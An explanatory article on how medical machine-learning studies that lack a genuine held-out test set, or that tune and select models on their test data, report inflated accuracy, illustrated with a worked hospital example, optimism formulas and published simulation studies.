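# Missing held-out test sets in medical AI studies and how they inflate reported accuracy

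## What is a held-out test set, and what does it mean to lack one?

A diagnostic machine learning model learns from past patients' data, such as scans, blood results or medical records, to estimate whether a new patient has a disease. Papers that present such models nearly always report how often the model is right, and readers take that number as a forecast of its accuracy on new patients. The number can serve as a forecast only if the researchers measured it on a held-out test set, which is a group of patients whose data played no part in building the model. Many published studies have no such set, or label a set as held-out even though they used it in building the model, and the accuracy they report is usually higher than the model would reach on new patients.

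### One study, three groups of patients

In this invented example, a hospital team wants to detect a disease from a blood sample. The team recruits 200 patients, measures 500 proteins in each patient's sample, and finds by biopsy that 40 patients have the disease. The model will be a decision tree, which sorts patients into small groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain protein is above a certain level. A patient's risk score is the share of earlier patients in the same group who had the disease.

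Before any modelling, the team randomly divides the patients into three groups, with one patient in five having the disease in each. The largest group, 120 patients, is the training data, from which the program learns the model's parameters, here which proteins to check and what cutoff levels to use. Ordinary training does not set a tree's depth, the number of checks it can make in a row. Depth is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher or an automated search has to choose. The team therefore grows three trees from the same 120 patients, with depths of 2, 5 and 10, and compares them on another 40 patients, called the tuning data because they are used to make such choices. The trees classify 33, 36 and 32 of the 40 correctly, so the team chooses depth 5. Tuning data can also be used to decide which features to keep, which type of model to use, or how high a score must be to count as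 positive.

The team has not yet used the data from the remaining 40 patients. It now freezes the tree, runs it once on these data and records the result. These patients are the held-out test set. Their data play no part in training, tuning or choosing the model, and are used only to measure the finished model's performance.

The same tree now has an accuracy of 97% on the training patients (116 of 120), 90% on the tuning patients (36 of 40) and 85% on the test patients (34 of 40). The 97% is its apparent performance, the score on the data it learned from. It is high partly because of overfitting, which means the tree has picked up chance patterns in those 120 patients that will not recur in others. The 90% may also be too high, because the team chose the tree that did best on those 40 patients. Statisticians use "optimism" to mean the reported score minus the score the same model would get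 on new patients from the same population. Only the 85% is free of systematic optimism, though it could still be too high or too low by chance because the test set has only 40 patients.

### What the scores measure

There are several ways of being right. On the 40 test patients the tree's answers fall out like this:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 6 | 4 | 10 |
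| Model negative | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Specificity is the share of disease-free patients whom it clears, 28 of 32, or 87.5%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly, 34 of 40, or 85%. When the disease is uncommon, accuracy can make a model look better than it is. A rule that called everyone healthy would be right for 32 of the 40 patients, or 80%, but would find none of the diseased ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, note this problem as a source of overoptimistic results, separate from any fault in the test data.

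Unlike these three figures, the AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on where the team puts the cut-off between positive and negative. The team computes it by pairing each of the 8 diseased patients with each of the 32 others, which makes 256 pairs, and counting the pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher risk score, with a tie counting as half. If the count is 224, the AUC is 224/256, or 0.875. The AUC is therefore the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Medical statisticians often call the AUC the c statistic, and Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, add that what counts as a good value depends on the context. Each of these measures tends to come out too high when a team computes it on its training patients.

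### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning researchers usually call the tuning data the "validation set". The standard definitions of training, validation and test sets come from Brian Ripley's 1996 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks*, which *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) uses as its reference point. In Ripley's definitions, the training set is for fitting the classifier's parameters, and the validation set is for tuning, such as choosing the number of hidden units in a neural network. The test set is "used only to assess the performance of a fully-specified classifier".

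Traditional clinical models had no settings to tune, as Walston and colleagues explain, so "validating" a model meant testing a finished one. Many clinicians therefore use "validation set" to mean what Ripley called a test set. For example, in a 2016 *JAMA* paper, Gulshan and colleagues described a well-known deep-learning system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They used "tuning set" and "validation set" for the data that Ripley would have called validation and test sets. A second team later reproduced the work using the terms "validation set" and "test set", and had to point out the change.

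Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, reviewed 201 papers on deep-learning diagnosis from medical images that used "validation" for a step in development. The word meant only tuning in 118 papers, only testing in 74, and both in 9. Medical journals used it much as other journals did, with 59% of their papers reserving it for tuning, compared with 58% elsewhere. Papers in journals with higher impact factors were somewhat more likely to use it for testing. The journal is therefore a poor guide to the meaning, and a reader who sees "AUC of 0.95 in the validation set" has to check how the study used those patients to know whether 0.95 is a test result.

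Guidelines also disagree on what "validation" means. The *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, written for studies that extract numerical features from medical images, reserves "validation set" for tuning data. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies, uses "validation data" for any data on which researchers evaluate a model. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report such studies, prefers "evaluation data" instead. "Tuning set", which Walston and colleagues accept as an alternative to "validation set", is unlikely to be misread.

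### Four ways to lack a test set

In the simplest case, a study doesn't split its data. The team trains its decision tree on all 200 patients, tests it on the same 200 and reports the result. This result is called apparent performance, and the paper has no evidence of how well the tree would work on other patients.

Other teams do split their data but use the test part twice. Suppose a team trains decision trees of three depths on 160 patients, scores each tree on the other 40, and reports the best score, 36 out of 40. Because the team used those 40 patients to choose the depth, they are tuning data, even if the paper calls them a test set, and no patients are left for a test. The team can still truthfully write that the model had never seen the test patients, since no patient is in both groups. In TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues say that evaluation data should be distinct from the data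 used for training, tuning hyperparameters and selecting a model. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, recommends using the test set ideally once, at the very end of the project. A cruder form of the same fault is to shuffle the patients and split them again until the result looks good. Collins and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, which means rerunning an analysis until something looks statistically significant.

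Cross-validation can make the problem harder to notice. The team divides the 200 patients into five parts, or folds, of 40. It trains a tree on four folds, scores it on the fifth, and rotates until every patient has received a prediction from a tree that did not train on that patient. The result is the average score over the five folds. This is a fair test if the team fixed the tree's depth in advance. It stops being fair if the team repeats the procedure for each of the three depths, gets averages of 82%, 88% and 80%, and reports the 88%, because the team then used the same folds to choose the depth and to score it. Each prediction still came from a tree that had not trained on that patient, but the diagnoses of all 200 patients influenced the choice of depth.

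The remaining fault happens before the split and is easy to miss because the split itself looks clean. The team uses all 200 patients to pick the ten proteins that differ most between the diseased and the healthy, and only then sets 40 patients aside. The diagnoses of those 40 therefore helped to pick the proteins, some of which will have made the list because of chance differences among the patients later used for testing. Balancing the two groups can cause a similar problem. If the team adds three copies of each diseased patient, to have 160 against 160, and splits afterwards, copies of the same person will end up in both the training and test sets.

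### Where these faults sit in the taxonomy of leakage

All four are forms of leakage, which happens when information from the test data, or information a doctor would not have in real use, reaches the model or the choices made in building it. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings.

Their first heading is a lack of clean separation between training and test data, which has four types: no test set, pre-processing on both sets together, feature selection on both sets together, and duplicate cases. The second heading covers features that the model should not use. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. The third heading covers test sets that do not match the population in the paper's claim. A test set can contain data older than the training data when the task is to predict the future. It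 can contain further images of patients from the training set when the claim is about new patients. It can also leave out the hard cases, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline diagnoses.

A study with no split falls under its own type, "no test set". Choosing the ten proteins using everyone's data counts as feature selection on both sets, and copying patients before the split counts as pre-processing. Neither tuning on the test part nor reporting the winning score from cross-validation has its own type. Both still come under the first heading, because Kapoor and Narayanan require the training and test data to stay separate through every step of pre-processing, modelling and evaluation. A count of studies with "no test set" may therefore include only those that never split their data, and leave out those that split it but then tuned on the test part.

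### Internal and external validation

Even an uncontaminated test set of 40 patients tests the tree only on people from one hospital, whose blood went through one laboratory. This is internal validation, which estimates performance on new patients from the same population by splitting or resampling the development data. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from another place, time or study. Authors sometimes call the held-out part of a random split "independent", which Collins and colleagues consider a misnomer, since both parts come from the same source. Kim and colleagues likewise insist that a held-out subset is not an external test, however carefully the team kept it separate. Walston and colleagues report some debate over whether later patients from the same hospital count as external, though they do under the main guidelines.

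Internal validation measures accuracy on new patients from the same population, while external validation measures it on patients from elsewhere, so a poor external result does not show that the internal one was wrong. Suppose the tree scores 85% on the held-out patients and 75% at a second hospital with older patients and a different blood analyser. The 85% may still have been accurate for the first hospital. Optimism means overestimating accuracy on new patients from the same population, so a study does not inflate its results merely by having only internal validation. External data can also become tuning data, as happens if the team tries three trees at the second hospital and keeps the best.

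### When a study needs no separate test set

A study without a held-out test set is not necessarily flawed, because machine-learning researchers have long accepted other ways to estimate accuracy. *Glossary of Terms* (Kohavi and Provost, 1998) describes an independent test set as the usual method and adds that cross-validation and the bootstrap are also common, especially when data are scarce. In the bootstrap, researchers refit the model on resampled copies of the data to estimate how much its apparent performance is inflated, then subtract that amount.

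Both methods work only if the validation repeats every step of model development, including the selection of variables. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, states this condition for internal validation in general. The hospital team therefore has to choose the ten proteins and the depth again each time it sets aside a fold of 40 patients, using only the other 160. Researchers call this nested cross-validation. If the team chooses the proteins beforehand from medical knowledge, without looking at the data, it doesn't have to repeat that choice for each fold. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a systematic review, applied the same standard to 110 cross-validated models, and only 25 met it.

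When the loop is complete, the team trains its final tree on all 200 patients and reports the score from the folds as an estimate of that tree's performance. The estimate uses all 40 diseased patients. The held-out set contained only eight, so one more missed diagnosis would have lowered the measured sensitivity from 75% to 62.5%.

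## Why does a model score too well on the data it was trained on?

The hospital team's decision tree scored 97% on its training patients and 85% on the test patients. The program chose the tree's checks and cutoffs because they worked on the training patients, so the tree would nearly always score higher on those patients than on others.

### How a tree learns chance patterns

Protein levels vary for many reasons besides disease, such as a recent meal, a cold or a small laboratory error. The program that grows the tree cannot distinguish a protein that rises because of the disease from one that happens to be high in the diseased patients. It picks whichever check best separates the two groups in the training data.

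Suppose that after four checks, one branch of the tree holds eight training patients, two with the disease and six without, and that none of the 500 proteins can help predict the disease any further. The best policy is to stop and call the whole group healthy, which would be right for about 75% of similar patients. But the depth setting allows a fifth check. Each protein has a 1 in 28 chance of being highest in exactly the two diseased patients, and the same chance of being lowest in them. Among 500 unrelated proteins, about 36 will therefore separate the two diseased patients from the other six by chance. The program picks one of these proteins, and the tree classifies all eight patients correctly.

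The fifth check is an example of overfitting because it raises the tree's score on the training patients but lowers its accuracy on new ones. If it flags one in four of the new patients who reach this branch, regardless of disease, the tree will be right for 62.5% of them, down from 75% without the check.

### Efron's formula for optimism

According to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021), the statistician Bradley Efron introduced the term "optimism" for this gap in 1986 and worked out its average size. The formula is easiest to follow when the model predicts a number, such as blood pressure, and the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

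Call a training patient's recorded outcome y and the trained model's prediction for that patient ŷ. Now imagine measuring the same patient again, with the same predictor values but fresh chance variation, and call the new outcome y*. Optimism is the average error on the fresh outcomes minus the average error on the training outcomes. (Low errors are good, so the subtraction runs the other way round than it does for accuracy, and a positive number still means that the model looks better than it is.)

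Multiplying out the two squared errors gives y*² − 2y*ŷ + ŷ² for the fresh outcome and y² − 2yŷ + ŷ² for the training outcome. The ŷ² terms cancel. On average y*² and y² cancel too, because both outcomes come from the same distribution. This leaves twice the average of yŷ minus twice the average of y*ŷ. Training never used y*, so it is independent of ŷ, and the average of their product is just the product of their averages. The difference is therefore twice the covariance of y and ŷ, and averaging over all n patients gives

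optimism = (2/n) × the sum of Cov(y, ŷ) over the training patients.

The covariance is large if a chance rise in a patient's recorded outcome would also have raised the model's prediction for that patient. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, describe the terms of the sum as "self-influence".

A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts a patient's outcome by averaging the outcomes of the k most similar training patients. For a training patient, these k include the patient's own record. If the chance variation in outcomes has variance s², the covariance between each training patient's outcome and prediction is s²/k, and the optimism is 2s²/k. With k = 10, the optimism is 0.2s². With k = 1, the model predicts each training patient's own outcome, so its training error is zero and its optimism is 2s².

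*Estimating prediction error for complex samples* (2017) gives Efron's theorem for a class of measures wider than squared error, including the deviance, a common measure of how well a logistic regression fits. The AUC compares pairs of patients instead of averaging an error over single patients, so researchers usually study its optimism by simulation.

### The linear regression case

Linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each predictor by a coefficient and adding up the results. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the coefficients that make the squared error on the training patients as small as possible. Each prediction then works out as a weighted sum of all n recorded outcomes. If the patient's own outcome has weight h in that sum, the covariance is hs². For a model with p coefficients, these own-outcome weights add up to exactly p over the n patients, so the formula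 becomes

optimism = 2ps²/n.

Half of this gap comes from a lower training error and half from a higher error on fresh outcomes. The noise in n outcomes can vary in n independent directions, and a model with p coefficients can match p of them. If the true relationship is linear, fitting therefore removes a share p/n of the noise from the training error, which averages s²(1 − p/n), where s² is the noise variance. The model's predictions still contain the noise it absorbed, which adds ps²/n to the error on fresh outcomes. Those outcomes also have their own noise, s², so the average error is s²(1 + p/n).

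With 100 patients, 20 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the expected training error is 0.8 and the expected error on fresh outcomes is 1.2. A model with the true coefficients would have an expected error of 1.0, so the fitted model looks better than the best possible model on the training data but is worse on fresh outcomes. Doubling the patients to 200 would halve the gap, with expected errors of 0.9 and 1.1.

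Real new patients also have new predictor values, which usually makes prediction harder. Rosset and Tibshirani calculate the extra error for least squares when the predictors follow a normal distribution. In the example it raises the error from 1.2 to about 1.25. The extra error is small when a model has few coefficients but grows quickly as their number approaches the number of patients:

| Coefficients, with 100 patients | Training error | Error on fresh outcomes, same predictor values | Error on new patients |
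|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.00 |

Someone who looked only at the training error would choose the model with 90 coefficients, which is by far the worst of the four.

### Perfect accuracy from pure noise

A diagnostic model usually sorts patients into two groups. A linear rule does this by giving each feature a weight, adding up the weighted values and classifying the patient as diseased if the total is above a cutoff. With two features, each patient is a point on a chart and the rule is a straight line across it.

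When three patients are plotted as points that do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate the diseased from the healthy under all eight possible labellings. With four patients at the corners of a square, a line can do this for 14 of the 16 labellings. It fails only for the two in which one pair of opposite corners is diseased and the other pair is healthy.

Thomas Cover worked out the count for any number of points in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one point at a time. Each labelling that a line could already separate becomes two if some separating line can pass through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Otherwise it remains one. For n patients and d features, with no special alignment among the points, the number of separable labellings is

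2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose a team records features of pure noise for 40 patients and labels each patient "diseased" or "healthy" by tossing a coin. With 10 features, the chance that some linear rule separates the two groups perfectly is about 0.2%. That chance rises to 50% with 19 features, 99.8% with 28, and 100% with 39. In every case, the rule is right for 50% of new patients on average, because their labels are coin tosses too.

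The 500 proteins in the hospital study are far more than this requires. A linear rule using all of them could perfectly separate the 120 training patients even if someone had shuffled the diagnoses.

Perfect separation takes even fewer features when one group is much larger than the other. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied this for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of disease. In large samples with normally distributed noise features, separation becomes almost certain above 0.5 features per patient if the groups are equal, but above only 0.255 if 90% of patients are in one group. In a study of 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, a little over 255 noise features would be enough. Features with a real connection to the disease lower the threshold further. When the groups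 are perfectly separated, logistic regression has no best-fitting coefficients, because larger ones always fit the training data better.

### Events per variable

Medical statisticians often judge the risk of overfitting by the number of events per variable. Austin and Steyerberg (2017), in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, define it as the number of patients in the smaller outcome group divided by the number of predictors the researchers considered. In a study of an uncommon disease, the patients with the disease are the smaller group, so adding thousands of healthy patients does not change the ratio. A predictor with three categories counts as two variables, because the model needs two coefficients for it.

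Predictors that the researchers tried and dropped also count as variables. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers, includes in this count all candidate predictors and any transformations and interactions that the researchers examined. The hospital team has 24 diseased training patients and 500 candidate proteins, or about 0.05 events per variable. Using the diagnoses to cut the list to ten proteins would not raise the figure to 2.4, because the team would still have searched 500 proteins, any of which could match the diagnoses by chance.

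For example, *Risk factors for hemorrhagic transformation after tenecteplase therapy in acute ischemic stroke* (2026) examined 14 candidate variables for bleeding in the brain after treatment with a clot-dissolving drug. Only 28 patients had such bleeding, so the study had two events per variable. Its model reached an AUC of 0.86 on the patients used to fit it, and the researchers called such estimates "likely optimistic".

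Researchers with a very large data set can measure optimism directly. They fit a model to a small sample of patients, then compare its score on that sample with its score on the remaining patients. Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues did this in *Internal validation of predictive models* (2001), using data on 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died. They fitted logistic regressions with eight predictors of death within 30 days to samples of 572 to 9,165 patients, which gave between 5 and 80 deaths per predictor. They confirmed that models score too well on their own samples, though their main purpose was to compare methods of correcting for this.

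Austin and Steyerberg used the same design to measure how the gap changed with sample size. Their data covered 16,237 patients hospitalised with heart failure, and their logistic regression used ten predictors of death within a year. They drew 1,000 samples at each of 20 sizes. At 10 events per variable, the average AUC was 0.763 on the sample and 0.725 on the remaining patients. At 100 events per variable, the figures were 0.746 and 0.741. As in linear regression, more data lowered the model's score on the sample slightly and raised its score on the remaining patients.

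### The effect of a weak signal

In *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) recreated the conditions of a small study using two large collections of British records. One came from prenatal screening for Down syndrome, with 785 cases among 466,309 records, and the other covered emergency caesarean deliveries, with 3,817 among 32,868 first-time mothers. They divided patients from each collection into many small data sets with about five events per variable and four controls for each case. They then fitted a logistic regression to each small set and scored it on that set and on all the other sets pooled.

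| | Down syndrome | Emergency caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | 3 | 5 |
| Small data sets | 50 | 150 |
| Cases in each | 15–16 | 25–26 |
| Average AUC on own data (range) | 0.915 (0.761–0.993) | 0.741 (0.602–0.856) |
| Average AUC on the other sets (range) | 0.886 (0.817–0.903) | 0.681 (0.581–0.709) |
| Average optimism | 0.029 | 0.060 |

The averages don't show how misleading a single small study can be. One Down syndrome model had an AUC of 0.993 on its own data, but none of the 50 models exceeded 0.903 on the other patients. Chance also lowered some models' scores. One had an AUC of only 0.761 on its own data, lower than any of the 50 had on the other patients.

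The optimism was twice as large for caesareans, although both sets of models had about five events per variable. This is probably because the predictors were less informative. If a disease changes the predictors a lot, most diseased patients rank above most healthy ones even when the coefficients are somewhat wrong. When the predictors are weak, many patients have similar scores, so small chance errors in the coefficients change their order. The two problems also differed in their predictors and numbers of cases, so the comparison can't isolate this effect.

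Smith and colleagues also simulated data with varying signal strengths and numbers of events, generating 1,000 data sets for each setting. With five or fewer events per variable, even the bootstrap correction tended to leave some optimism, particularly when the true AUC was 0.71 or lower.

For many years the usual advice was to have at least ten events per variable. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a review of studies published in July 2020, found that about three in four had fewer. But the evidence for that minimum is weak. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) noted that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported it, and found that total sample size also matters.

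Newer formulas account for signal strength. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, applied one to a logistic regression with 12 predictors and a disease affecting 10% of patients. By this formula, keeping overfitting within the same limit requires 34.3 events per variable if the model's true AUC is 0.65, 11.6 if it is 0.75 and 5.3 if it is 0.85. Their simulations showed that the formula underestimates the sample size needed when the signal is strong. At an AUC of 0.85, a study needs at least 50% more patients, or about eight events per variable, which is still far below the requirement for a weak signal.

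### Flexible models

All these figures are for logistic regression, which only adds up weighted predictors. More flexible methods can fit more patterns, including more chance patterns. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) compared logistic regression with single decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines and random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training patients.

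One simulation study used data from three groups of patients, who had head and neck cancer, serious brain injury or minor head injury. The researchers copied each patient between 6 and 20 times to enlarge the data sets, and generated new outcomes from models they had fitted, so that they knew the true pattern. They then trained each method on increasingly large samples, aiming for an optimism in AUC below 0.01. For serious brain injury, logistic regression needed 18 to 23 events per variable. The random forest reached the target only when another random forest had generated the outcomes, and then needed 163 events per variable. For minor head injury, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines never reached it.

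The random forests scored far too well on the training data, but they did about as well as logistic regression on the validation data. They probably benefited somewhat from copies of the same patients, with identical predictor values, appearing in both datasets. The researchers also mostly used the software's default settings, and other settings might have made the training scores less inflated.

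Applied studies do not always check whether they have enough data for such methods. *Artificial Intelligence and Child Abuse and Neglect* (Lupariello, Sussetto and colleagues, 2023) reviewed seven models, most of them meant to detect abuse, and found that none of the studies had calculated events per variable. Two of the studies had fewer than 200 cases in total.

### Perfect training scores

Flexible models often fit their training data perfectly or nearly so. In *Establishment and Validation of a Model of Indwelling Nasogastric Tube in Patients*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on 442 stroke patients to predict who would need a feeding tube. Its AUC was 1.000 on those patients and 0.853 on 111 held-out patients from the same hospital. The paper also plots the test results of all nine candidate models, so these results may have had some influence on which model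 was chosen. However, five-fold cross-validation within the training group gave a similar AUC of 0.850.

*Smoking Gun or Circumstantial Evidence* used random forests to identify genetic variants that affect disease risk. One forest had an AUC of 0.998 on its training data, almost the same as the stroke model's, but only 0.687 on its test data. The gap disappeared when the researchers stopped the trees from forming groups smaller than 10% of the sample.

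Random forests score so well on their training data because each patient's own diagnosis helps determine the prediction for that patient. With the usual sampling method, about 63% of the trees include any given training patient, and trees that keep splitting until their groups are very small will mostly reproduce that patient's diagnosis. No tree was trained on a new patient, so the forest has to rely on similar patients, and its accuracy depends on whether they tend to have the same diagnosis.

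The nearest-neighbour model with k = 1 is the extreme case, because it is right for 100% of its training patients whatever the data. If the diagnoses were assigned by coin toss, it would be right for 50% of new patients. If instead the diseased and healthy patients form two clearly separate groups, but 5% of the recorded diagnoses are wrong at random, the model agrees with the recorded diagnosis of 90.5% of new patients, and no model could average more than 95%. Memorising the errors lowers its accuracy somewhat, but each error affects only the few new patients who most resemble the mislabelled one.

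Large neural networks often have far more parameters than training cases, so many parameter settings fit those cases perfectly. Some of these settings would give erratic predictions for new patients. Ordinary training changes the parameters in small steps and tends to arrive at settings whose predictions vary smoothly between similar cases. This is one explanation for why the networks can still work on new patients, though researchers have not settled how much it explains. A large enough network can reach 100% training accuracy whether the diagnoses it is trained on are correct or shuffled, but only the network trained on correct diagnoses will do better than chance on new patients.

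## Why does picking the best-scoring model inflate its reported accuracy?

The hospital team's tree scored 90% on the tuning patients but only 85% on the test patients, probably because the team had kept the best of three trees.

Suppose each of the three trees would classify 85% of new patients correctly. Each would then get 34 of the 40 tuning patients right on average, but the number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 patients. If the trees made their mistakes independently, the best of the three would average about 36 out of 40, so the team would report about 90% accuracy for a tree whose accuracy is 85%.

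The highest of the three scores tends to overstate that tree's accuracy. A tree is more likely to come first if chance has raised its score than if chance has lowered it, and that luck does not carry over to new patients. If the team had picked a single tree in advance, its score would be a fair estimate.

### The best of many useless models

The effect is easiest to see with models that know nothing. Take 25 patients with the disease and 25 without, and a model that gives out risk scores at random. Its true AUC is 0.5, but its AUC on these 50 patients will vary by chance. With n₁ diseased and n₂ healthy patients and no tied scores, the standard deviation is

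√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂)],

which here is √(51/7,500), or about 0.082. Roughly one useless model in nine will have an AUC above 0.6.

Now suppose a team scores many such models on the same 50 patients and keeps the best. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 100 lies 2.51 above it, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. Multiplying by 0.082 and adding 0.5 gives the average AUC of the winner:

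| Useless models tried | Best AUC, 25 patients per group | Best AUC, 250 patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Each of these best-scoring models would have an AUC of 0.5 on new patients. Smith and colleagues fitted caesarean models to real predictors, and those models averaged an AUC of 0.681 on other patients. The best of 100 useless models appears to score higher than that on these 50 patients.

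The best score rises slowly with the number of models tried. Going from 10 models to 100 adds 0.08, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.06. The number of patients matters much more. Testing on ten times as many patients cuts the best score's excess over 0.5 to less than a third of its original size. With 250 patients per group, a team would have to try roughly a million useless models to get a best score of 0.63, which takes only ten models with 25 patients per group.

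The scores of real candidate models are correlated. The models are usually trained on the same patients, so they tend to make errors on the same test patients, and much of the chance error in their scores is shared. Suppose every pair of scores has a correlation of r. The chance error in each score then has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score up or down together and averages out to zero, so it doesn't affect which model scores best or inflate the best score on average. The inflation comes from the models' separate parts, which have a standard deviation √(1 − r) times that of the whole error, so the best model's excess shrinks by the same factor. On the 50 patients, the best of 100 useless models averages 0.65 if r is 0.5, about the same inflation as with 16 independent models. If r is 0.9, it averages 0.57, which is less inflation than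 with three independent models.

Inflation is also smaller when the candidates differ in quality. A model that is far better than the rest will come first with or without luck, so its score is close to its true accuracy. Inflation is largest when many candidates are about equally good.

Choosing the model with the highest score is still reasonable, because it is usually the best guess available. The error is reporting that same score as the model's accuracy.

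### Early experiments on tuning

Statisticians have long known that choosing a model and assessing it are separate tasks. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) credits Stone (1974) with first clearly distinguishing cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing one. The two uses became mixed again in gene-expression research, where a study might measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients and have no patients to spare for a test set.

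Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested what happens when researchers report the lowest cross-validated error they found while tuning. They generated at least 1,000 artificial data sets, each with two classes of 20 samples and pure noise for the 6,000 gene measurements. They then tuned two kinds of classifier on each data set. The first, shrunken centroids, pulls both class averages towards the overall average, then assigns a sample to the class whose average it most resembles. Its one setting is the strength of this pull. The second, a support vector machine, had two settings and used only three genes. The researchers selected these genes afresh each time they left out a sample, so gene selection did not add to the inflation.

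For each data set, Varma and Simon kept the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, trained the final classifier on all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones. It misclassified 50.0% of the new samples on average, the rate expected by chance. But the lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. In more than a fifth of the data sets, it was over 20 percentage points too low. When the researchers repeated the tuning inside every cross-validation fold, nearly all of this bias disappeared.

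They also argued that the problem affects every form of cross-validation. Suppose K settings have the same true error, and each estimate is independent and equally likely to fall above or below it. The chance that all K estimates fall above it is (1/2)^K. With ten settings, the lowest estimate is therefore below the true error 99.9% of the time.

Researchers choose between methods as well as settings. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, took gene measurements from 62 colon samples and 102 prostate samples, some cancerous and some normal, and shuffled the diagnoses so that the genes could no longer predict them. On each of 20 shuffled versions, they cross-validated 124 classifiers, built from ten common methods with different settings and ways of selecting genes. The median error across all classifiers and shuffles was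 43% for the colon data and 52% for the prostate data. When they took only the lowest of the 124 errors from each shuffle, the median fell to 31% for colon and 41% for prostate. The baseline for the colon data is 35% rather than 50%, because 40 of the 62 samples were tumours and calling every sample a tumour would have been wrong for 35% of them.

Most of the bias in the colon data came from choosing between methods. When Boulesteix and Strobl fixed the number of genes and the way of selecting them, the median lowest error was already 34% for the colon data and 46% for the prostate data. Trying all 124 variants lowered it by another 3 percentage points for colon and 5 for prostate. Variants of one method tend to make the same mistakes, so trying them adds less bias than trying the same number of independent models would.

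### Tuning on data with a real signal

Results from pure noise show that the bias exists, but they exaggerate its usual size. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 benchmark data sets with 2 to 60 features, including some on breast cancer, diabetes, heart disease and thyroid disease. They compared two ways of evaluating a classifier with only two hyperparameters: tuning it once on all the data and then cross-validating it with the settings fixed, or repeating the tuning in every fold.

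Tuning on all the data gave a lower error than the second procedure in all 13 cases. The gap ranged from 0.02 percentage points to 1.19 points on the breast cancer data, where the errors were 26.3% and 27.5%. On the thyroid data they were 3.7% and 4.3%, so the error reported after tuning on all the data left out about one mistake in eight.

These gaps are far smaller than the 8 and 12 points that Varma and Simon found. The benchmarks had few features, those features had a real connection to the outcome, and most of the data sets were larger. Even so, a gap of one point can decide which method appears to be best. When Cawley and Talbot compared three good classifiers fairly on the breast cancer data, the classifiers' error rates differed by only 0.2 points.

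The bias also favours some methods over others. Many earlier papers had tuned on only the first five of each benchmark's 100 random splits and reused the median settings for all 100. On the heart data, this shortcut lowered the error of Cawley and Talbot's main classifier by 1.01 points but that of a competing method by only 0.27. A comparison can therefore be wrong even if the researchers tune every method in the same flawed way.

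Too much tuning can also make the model itself worse. Cawley and Talbot tried a version of their classifier with a separate setting for each feature. For the heart data, this meant 14 settings instead of the simple version's two. The extra settings reduced the cross-validated squared error, which guided the tuning, from 42.6 to 37.0, but the share of test patients misclassified rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. The search had fitted the settings to chance patterns in the data, much as a tree with too many checks does.

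### Roth's comparison across 2,047 data sets

Software can now try many algorithms and settings automatically, which makes it easy to pick the best-scoring model. Gherbon, Cuț and colleagues (2026) write in *Smart Technologies in the Management of Metabolic Syndrome and Oral Health* that choosing the best of many algorithms or automated pipelines on the same test data is one source of inflated results in models of metabolic syndrome.

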